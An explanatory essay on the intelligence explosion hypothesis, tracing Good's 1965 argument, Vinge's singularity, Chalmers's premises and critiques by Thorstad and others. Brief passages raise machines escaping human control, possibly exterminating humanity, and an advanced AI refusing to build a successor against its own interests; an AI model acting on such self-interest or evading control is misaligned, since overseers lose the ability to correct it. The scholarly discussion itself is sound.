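# The Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis and the Engineering of AI Systems

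## Good's argument and what computer science set out to build

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The British statistician Irving John Good named the idea and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades afterwards, most computer scientists treated it as speculation and worked on systems that do defined tasks well. Engineers returned to the idea once AI systems began to write much of the code at the companies that develop them, because writing that code is part of the design work Good had in mind.

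Recursive self-improvement is any process in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build the next. The gains may grow, stay level or shrink with each round. An intelligence explosion is the case in which they grow quickly.

### The argument of 1965

The argument occupies one paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and drew the rest from that definition and a single observation about it. In steps:

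1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good took these to include machines better than itself.
4. Each new machine could do the same again, so machine intelligence would rise in an "explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
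5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He did not estimate how much better each machine would be than its predecessor, how long it would take to build or what it would cost. Whether step 4 describes runaway improvement or a series of shrinking gains depends on those quantities. Good also defined the machine only by comparison with people, but steps 3 and 4 require it to design something better than itself.

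Only step 5 requires the machine to be docile. A machine that was not docile would still set off the explosion, but people would lose the benefit of having made their last invention. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile. He opened the paper by saying that the survival of mankind depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and a few pages later he acknowledged that the human race might become redundant.

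Good also answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story he had read, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good saw no great obstacle here, since such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

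That last remark is important, though Good made it in an aside. If it is right, a single increase in budget separates a machine not worth buying from one that starts an intelligence explosion, and the world would have little time with machines at the human level. Good gave no calculation to support it.

### The engineering paper around the paragraph

Good's paper runs to more than fifty pages before its references, but only about four of them concern ultraintelligent machines and their value. The longest section, about twenty pages, deals with groups of brain cells. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to an assembly of neurons that fire together. Good modified this into a "subassembly" theory, in which smaller groups stay active after an assembly has stopped firing and so carry its associations forward. He used the theory to explain how a brain, or a machine,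 might store meanings and recall them.

Good wanted the theory because he had a particular machine in mind. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and they work in parallel far more than the parts of any computer of the time did. Electronic parts might run a million times faster than neurons, but he doubted that speed alone would make up the difference. So he assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "ultraparallel" and would contain a very large artificial neural net, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters and receivers to link its units. The net would be used alongside a conventional computer and a large information store. He allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need less spare capacity than a brain, which needs it because neurons are unreliable.

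The net would learn much as a child does, from reward and punishment, which engineers call positive and negative reinforcement. Under Good's rule, each artificial connection, or synapse, has one of a fixed set of strengths. The strength has a small chance of moving up one step when the machine uses the connection successfully, and a small chance of moving down when the connection lies idle for long enough. The chances must be small, or the strengths would change too fast for the machine to be useful. Such a net might learn the meanings of words from experience, without its designers first having to solve every problem in the theory of meaning.

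Good expected people to find the right design by "the usual scientific method of successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment". Only later machines would come from ultraintelligent designers, and he declined to guess what principles those would use.

Good worried about money, since simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that such a machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that funders would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even that would be hard to raise without a machine to show them. At the exchange rate of the day, the brain simulation would cost hundreds of times that amount.

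Good predicted that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though he labelled his conclusions as mainly his own opinions.

The two parts of the paper hardly depend on each other. The explosion argument concerns what a machine can do, not how it works inside, so it would stand even if the subassembly theory were false. Nothing in the fifty pages on neurons and meaning tests whether an explosion would follow. Good's guess about the design was broadly right. AI companies today build large artificial neural networks that run in parallel and are partly trained by reinforcement, though they do not use the radios in his design.

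### Where the idea came from, and its moving dates

Alan Turing had already thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think, a view he gave in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Good added a mechanism, in which machines design their successors.

Good's argument first appears in a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) mostly discusses the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good remarked that once engineers had a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", they could set it to work on designing a better one. He wrote that an explosion would "clearly" occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result would be either Utopia or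 the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. He added that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

The lecture contains two further ideas that the 1965 paragraph leaves out. One concerns learning, which Good defined as a change of procedure, in the light of experience, that tends to improve the procedure. In learning "of type II", the method for making such changes also improves, and there can be higher types. But a machine that rewards itself for improving has to detect its improvements. Good could point to a formula that scores how well a method separates data into clusters of points in simple sorting problems, but he did not find it easy to provide such a criterion for anything more general.

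Good's other idea was that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size". The world would then go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore welcomed attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described a route to the explosion that began with animal intelligence. He proposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and for a further small percentage they could reach "the level of the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was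 built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This argument comes closest to giving a reason for the later claim about doubling the cost. Newton's brain was built like anyone else's, so if the price depends on the amount of brain, a machine with a genius's intelligence should cost only a little more than one with average intelligence. The argument includes the cost of the hardware but not the cost of finding the right design.

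The 1962 essay is also more cautious than the famous paragraph. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that people might have to settle for machines with huge memories and little insight. In that case, he hoped specially bred human geniuses would bring about explosive progress. A note raised the possibility that a brain beyond a certain number of neurons would face insuperable problems of organisation, just as firms and countries can grow too large. Good still thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. The book's editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make headway on them.

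Good's predicted dates changed over time. In the IBM lecture he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that by 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. In the 1962 essay Good also estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion.

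All these dates passed without an intelligence explosion. This counts against the method behind them, which relied heavily on comparing the number and speed of electronic parts with those of neurons. It does not refute Good's argument, which is about what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed and includes no date.

### "Singularity"

Writers often use "singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion, but the word has a looser meaning. Its best-known source is the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the moment when technology creates entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He held that "our old models must be discarded" after that point and that forecasters can no longer predict what will happen. He said he would be surprised if this moment came before 2005 or after 2030.

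Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might develop superhumanly intelligent computers, large computer networks and their users might together "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He treated Good's mechanism as a consequence of superhuman intelligence, arguing that progress speeds up once a greater intelligence drives it and may include the creation of still greater intelligences on shorter time scales. Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but faulted him for not pursuing its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

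He also described how the singularity might not happen. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, computer hardware would level off before matching it, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with a different argument from Good's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two main arguments for a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec and later Kurzweil championed the hardware argument, which holds that machines will soon exceed people because computer speed doubles about every eighteen months. The other is Good's, which the philosopher David Chalmers has since set out premise by premise. Good's argument requires machines to do the engineering, whereas the hardware argument requires only that human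 engineers keep doubling computer speed.

"Intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism, while "singularity" refers to an event or a limit to prediction. Either could occur without the other. Brain implants might cause Vinge's singularity without any machine designing another, and machines might improve their successors quickly while people could still follow what was happening. Mathematicians also use "singularity" in a stricter sense, for a quantity that grows past every finite level by a fixed date, but neither Good nor Vinge derived that kind of growth.

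### What computer science set out to build

The field of AI began with self-improvement as a research goal, but without the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence once someone has described it precisely enough. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". Self-improvement is the fifth of their seven topics. In three sentences, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself, that some schemes for this exist, and that the question deserves further and more abstract study.

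McCarthy and colleagues also judged in the proposal that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than weak computers. Good's neuron counts could not reveal this difficulty. They also called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. With such a test, an engineer can score a program, change it and score it again.

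Later definitions of AI keep to this pattern. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, describes the field as "the study of intelligent computational agents". An agent is anything that acts in an environment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose own textbook has shaped much AI teaching, define the subject through agents that receive percepts and perform actions, and Russell has given the goal a mathematical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Write f for the rule by which an agent turns what it has perceived into what it does next. Let E be the class of environments in which it acts, U a performance measure that scores the results, and V(f, E, U) the score one should expect. A perfectly rational agent is then the rule with the highest expected score:

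f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, E, U)

Engineers can rarely build that agent. They can write down rules for flawless chess, for example, but no computer could carry them out in time. Russell therefore proposed a humbler target, the best program P that a given machine M can run:

P_opt = argmax over P in 𝒫(M) of V(Agent(P, M), E, U)

Here 𝒫(M) is the set of all programs that run on M. Neither formula refers to human beings. A program that routes parcels can reach this optimum on its own machine while having no other ability. An engineer can move towards it by small improvements without needing a superhuman system.

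In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) takes a more theoretical approach. He treats AI as the branch of computer science that asks whether, and how far, cognition is computable. Cognition here includes language, perception, reasoning, learning and other mental processes. A process is computable if some algorithm, a finite and unambiguous procedure that comes to an end, turns its inputs into the right outputs. Some researchers pursue AI as engineering and others as a theory of the human mind, but Rapaport asks whether cognition of any kind, human or not, can be written as a program. He argues that nobody has produced a generally accepted mathematical proof that cognition is not computable.

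If he is right, logic does not rule out the human-level machine that Good's argument requires. That does not mean anyone can build one. Rapaport again uses chess as an example. Perfect play is computable, yet a complete tree of moves and replies would need more space and time than the universe contains. There is even less reason to conclude that a human-level machine could design a better one. Computability concerns what programs can do, so it does not settle how fast one program would lead to the next, which is the subject of Good's explosion.

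Rapaport also gives an example of the working method. Researchers want a program to identify pictures of cats. They build one, show it pictures of cats and of other things, and count its right and wrong answers. They then show the same pictures to a large random sample of people and use the human score as a standard. The program might score below, at or above that standard. A higher score would be welcome, but the procedure does not require it.

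Commercial work followed the same course. According to the histories that Muehlhauser collected, the first AI researchers had hoped for general intelligence within a few decades, but after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. Companies turned to "expert systems", programs for one specialised job. One of these, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. R1 came nowhere near general human intelligence, so its success is also evidence against Good's guess that machines would be of little use below a critical size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most AI researchers and developers simply want to build useful and profitable artefacts and spend little time on abstract definitions of intelligence.

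### How engineers make an AI system today

Most leading AI systems are now neural networks. Engineers write a program that learns the system's behaviour, rather than writing out that behaviour line by line. For example, a program might receive the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the outputs 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and must find the rule, which is to square the input. A neural network produces its answers using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program measures the error in an answer and calculates which way to nudge each parameter to reduce it. Repeating this over many examples is called training. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict what comes next.

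Developers then refine the network with further training, called post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, found that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training. When training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the developers run the network, which takes inputs from users or other programs and returns text, code or actions. To evaluate the network, they give it tasks with known answers or agreed scoring rules and record how well it does, as in the cat-picture example but on a larger scale.

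All of this takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Engineers often measure it by counting arithmetic operations. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would carry out about 8.6 × 10^24 operations if they ran continuously for a hundred days. A company has to divide its compute among training new systems, running existing ones and testing research ideas.

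AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making such systems better: thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data, training networks and evaluating them. For example, a researcher might suspect that repeated documents in the training text make a network perform worse. She writes code to find and remove them, trains two small networks, one on the original text and one on the cleaned text, and gives both the same tests. If the network trained on the cleaned text scores better, she repeats the comparison with larger networks, and if the gain persists, her colleagues adopt the change for the next full training run. Good's "successive approximation" looks much like this in practice. Many of the changes researchers try make no difference or make things worse, but the experiments still take compute and time.

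The phrase "design of machines" now has to cover this work, which consists of separate tasks. A system that can only write the code to find repeated documents is far from ultraintelligent, yet it has taken over one of the researcher's tasks. Good's argument begins with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but recursive self-improvement can begin much earlier, with a machine that is useful for some of the work. The speed of improvement then depends on both the tasks the machine has taken over and those people still have to do.

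## The argument premise by premise

Good's paragraph makes several claims without separating them. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) separates them into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described Chalmers's paper as the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

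### Three premises and a conclusion

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He assumes for the time being that intelligence is a single quantity and that one can compare it between systems. The argument then runs:

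1. Equivalence premise: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

In the argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries in all. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect the later steps within years, but the argument does not depend on that.

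A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban on research, or a lack of interest could each be one. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater. On Chalmers's definition, if machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, that inability is not a defeater, and the amplification premise is false.

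Shortages are harder to classify. Suppose that AI systems have excellent ideas for their successors but too few chips to test them. Chalmers admits that one could call the shortage a defeater, or one could say that the systems never had the capacity. There is no superintelligence in either case, but the argument fails only on the second reading.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests, a possibility that had not worried Good.

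The argument is valid, because the conclusion follows by applying one rule twice: if A is true, and A leads to B, then B is true. But doubts about the premises add up. Someone who gives each of the three premises a 70% chance should give only about a 34% chance that all of them are true.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He added that an intelligence explosion could in principle start below the human level, with any system able to design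 a sufficiently better one.

The extension premise depends on an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction yields human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is still the same brain. Machine learning does look extendible, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers of language models have made progress this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the premise so that AI itself creates AI+. Chalmers's version is easier to defend because it lets people extend the method.

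Machines have to take over as designers only in the amplification premise, and most of the dispute is about that.

### Whether the gains hold

Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. He writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them, and defines each later machine as one created by its predecessor and more intelligent than it by at least δ. If every machine in the series can produce the next, and if enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, then AI++ follows by mathematical induction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this repetition is only implicit in Good's paragraph.

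The induction requires each machine to be able to produce the next. Chalmers supports this step with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, under this thesis, if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

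Chalmers's own illustration of how this could fail is a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. Starting both series at 100 gives:

| Generation | Each gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

The steady series passes a hundred times its starting level at generation 49. The halving series never exceeds about 1.214 times its starting level, although every machine in it is better than the one before. Both series reach the same level in the first generation, so an observer who saw only that first success could not tell which series had begun.

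Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If the first gain is 10% and later gains are a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, capability grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion in practice.

The table shows the gain per generation but not how long each generation takes. At one generation a week, the steady series reaches its hundredfold gain in under a year; at one a year, it takes half a century. Chalmers therefore treats a "speed explosion" separately. If machines always need two years of their own working time to build a successor twice as fast, the first round takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many rounds would fit into four years if physics allowed it. Faster hardware could make up for somewhat weaker gains, but it cannot raise the halving series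 above its ceiling.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, that his definitions rule out such a series because each increase must be at least δ. This is logically correct, but the objection then applies to the claim that a next machine with that large an increase will exist. Chalmers accepted that this was the key issue. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had concentrated on it.

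The thesis needs to hold for only one type of machine and a limited number of steps, about 49 in the example above. Chalmers shows that it can also concern a capacity other than general intelligence, as long as that capacity is "self-amplifying", meaning that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only to the extent that other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rose with it.

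A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of the argument. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains set limits that teaching cannot remove. The parody does not refute Good, because engineers can enlarge a machine in ways that teachers cannot enlarge a pupil's brain. But it does show that the form of his argument cannot establish the conclusion without a defense of proportionality for machines in particular.

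### Better than people and better than itself

A machine that designs better than any human may still be unable to design anything better than itself. Suppose the best human designer scores 100 and the best machine this person could design scores 90. A machine scoring 120 would surpass every human designer, but the best machine it could design might score only 110, so its successors would get worse.

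Chalmers bridges the gap with a fact about where the first machine comes from, which is that people build it. Write H for the human designers, M for their machine, and B(x) for the best machine that x can design. M cannot be better than the best machine people can design. As the better designer, M can also design something better than people can:

M ≤ B(H) < B(M)

M can therefore design a machine better than M. In the example, people whose best design scores 90 could not have built a machine that scores 120, so the awkward case does not arise. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, but it does not show how large the improvement is, and every step of the halving series satisfies this inequality.

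The bridge also requires H to mean the same thing in both places. Good and Chalmers both compare the machine with individual people, but companies build AI systems with large teams, specialised tools and decades of published research. A machine could be a better designer than each engineer at a company and still be a worse designer than the company that made it. In that case M ≤ B(company), but B(M) need not be greater than B(company).

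One repair is to compare the team with many copies of the machine. Chalmers's formal version takes the starting point, AI₀, to be "us", which may mean people collectively, and in his reply to critics he imagines hundreds of AI+ systems working at enormous speed. The copies would also inherit the company's code and experimental results. But they need chips to run on, and a thousand copies of one system may all overlook something that one of a thousand different people would notice. Companies can test whether a given number of copies outperforms a given research team.

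Training raises another difficulty, because engineers choose a network's training procedure, data and compute but do not set its parameters themselves. Applying the bridge therefore requires showing that the machine is better than its makers at making those choices, not just that it scores highly at mathematics or conversation.

Evolution shows how the bridge can mislead in such cases. Evolution has no design skill, yet it produced humans, who have a good deal. By the reasoning above, humans should have been able to build something better than themselves as soon as they could design anything, but they went many thousands of years without doing so. Evolution made up for its lack of skill with hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and a better designer with far fewer trials may do worse. If an AI system's abilities likewise come mainly from a vast amount of compute, a cleverer designer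 with the same compute might improve on it only slightly.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a related objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), quoted in Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Walsh objected that the argument confuses intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. He cited Chalmers's remark that people who produce AI by machine learning will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. This is a bad example because people do the improving. The objection applies better to the amplification premise, where the machine must do it. It loses much of its force when the task is AI research itself, and how well machines do that can be measured.

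### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

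He warns against assuming that a growth trend will continue. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Chalmers can reply that his conclusion requires much less. If superintelligence means a hundredfold gain, a figure he uses for illustration, growth of about 17% a year would achieve it within thirty years. That is fast, but many technologies have improved at such rates for decades. The demand for extraordinary evidence therefore applies most strongly to forecasts of an explosion within days or months. But even the slower version requires some reason to expect the gains to last.

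Thorstad's most general reason for doubting that they will is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the researcher. The best answer is that the number and skill of the researchers would also be rising. If AI systems do the research, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one, so progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the effort grows fast enough. Thorstad says that his point concerns what a fixed amount of research yields and leaves open how much research machines will do. Only data can show whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

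Bottlenecks would also slow the loop. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times as fast. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and some algorithms may already be near the best possible. Thorstad concludes in one place that a single bottleneck would slow growth and in another that it would be enough to halt an explosion. His example supports the weaker claim. A tenfold acceleration would fit ten years of progress into one, which many people would call explosive, and engineers could then work on whatever was still slow. But if some stage has a fixed minimum length, more intelligence elsewhere cannot make a generation shorter than that. Researchers would need to measure how long such stages are and whether they can work around them.

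Physical limits are the least disputed of Thorstad's reasons. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, packing in more of them makes chips harder to cool, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a ceiling, but argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just beneath it. Better algorithms can also raise performance on existing chips. These replies concern how far intelligence could eventually rise. Thorstad is also worried about pace, because finding a way around each physical obstacle takes time even if the ceiling is distant.

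He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware capacity. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in compute have brought at best linear gains on the usual measures. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. These comparisons depend heavily on the measure. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, so we can conclude little from this evidence until we know which scale matters for designing machines.

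Thorstad's case is most convincing where he examines the positive arguments. Chalmers defends proportionality in a few sentences. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs worth far more than 10%. His example is Turing, who he thinks was only a little better at design than the average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation, from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And Turing's machines may have had no design ability, in which case they are no evidence about a second generation.

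Chalmers's best reply is that intelligent designers need not improve systems in small steps. They can identify a promising kind of system that is quite different from their current one and move directly to it, so they are less likely to get stuck. This is a reason to doubt one kind of limit on progress, but not a reason to expect dozens of proportionate gains in a row. Thorstad is right that the Turing example doesn't provide such a reason either. Better evidence would be a record of how much each of several generations of AI systems contributed to the next.

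Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* (2014) is more detailed. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but too modest. For instance, training a system on the entire Library of Congress might well improve it, but people already have that library and are not superintelligent. Other reasons, such as the chance that a single software insight will be enough, seem to Thorstad to restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low. Bostrom also infers that recalcitrance fell over the history of computer hardware by assuming that research effort stayed roughly constant, when it rose steeply. These criticisms do not rule out an explosion, and Thorstad does not claim that they do.

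Some later defenders argue for a weaker claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to the philosophical critics, defines the hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but holds that self-improvement could still change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Neither version requires growth through many orders of magnitude, so much of Thorstad's case does not apply to them.

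### The charge of faith

In *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argue that nobody is entitled to believe the conclusion of Chalmers's argument. They call this belief fideistic, meaning that it is held on faith, with little or no evidence. They accept that the argument is valid and do not say that its conclusion is false.

Bringsjord and his co-authors recognise two respectable grounds for believing in a momentous event that nobody has yet seen. An empiricist relies on direct perception of the event, which is unavailable here. A rationalist relies on a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. Anyone who believes without either is a fideist. The charge of fideism therefore depends on whether Chalmers's three premises are probable. Bringsjord and his co-authors say they are not, partly because human minds might exceed what any ordinary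 computer can compute, which is a question for the theory of computation.

Another reason was the state of AI in 2012. They wrote that a sharp toddler conversed far better than any machine, and that no machine could take a mathematical specification of a function and write a program to compute it, even for beginners' exercises. Vinge replied in the same volume that the programming test sounded feasible with the computers of the day. Such programming has since become routine. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs, with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Machines now hold conversations too. These developments have overturned the empirical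 case from 2012. They make the equivalence premise considerably more probable than it looked then, but they support the amplification premise much less.

Bringsjord and his co-authors also searched the literature for an account of how AI+ would differ from human intelligence, and found none. They did not count greater speed as a difference, since an alien that played perfect chess by brute calculation would not impress anyone. Chalmers had offered a way around the problem two years earlier by replacing intelligence with a specific capacity such as programming. Vinge suggested taking a machine that can pass for human in conversation and running it much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" and expected real superintelligence to involve much more.

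Vinge also objected to the standard of proof. He wrote that technology forecasts can rarely meet the tests of science, so planners should consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that favour one over another. That is reasonable advice for planning, but anyone who claims that an explosion will happen still has to show that the amplification premise is probable, and neither Good's paragraph nor Chalmers's example of Turing is enough to show that.

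## What it means for one machine to be more intelligent than another

A record of how much each generation of AI systems gained over the last would help to settle whether the gains hold, but researchers would first have to measure them. Good wrote of machine intelligence as something that rises, and Chalmers assumed for the sake of argument that every system has an intelligence value. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord separates two difficulties with assigning such values: researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, and even if they agreed which of any two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide what numbers to give them.

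### Agreeing on what rises

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Most AI researchers instead measure what a system can do, which Chollet thinks is the wrong quantity. Suppose two programs each solve 80% of a set of puzzles, one after a hundred practice examples and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. His ARC-AGI benchmarks test this kind of intelligence with puzzles that people find easy and that memorisation does not help to solve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only an aptitude for that class of puzzle.

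Chollet has since called intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which becomes pointless once the ball is nearly a sphere. Intelligence in this sense cannot explode for long. But a nearly perfect learner with ten times the data and compute would still pick up more skills, so Good's machines could keep increasing their lead over people after their intelligence had levelled off, at a rate set by the supply of data and compute.

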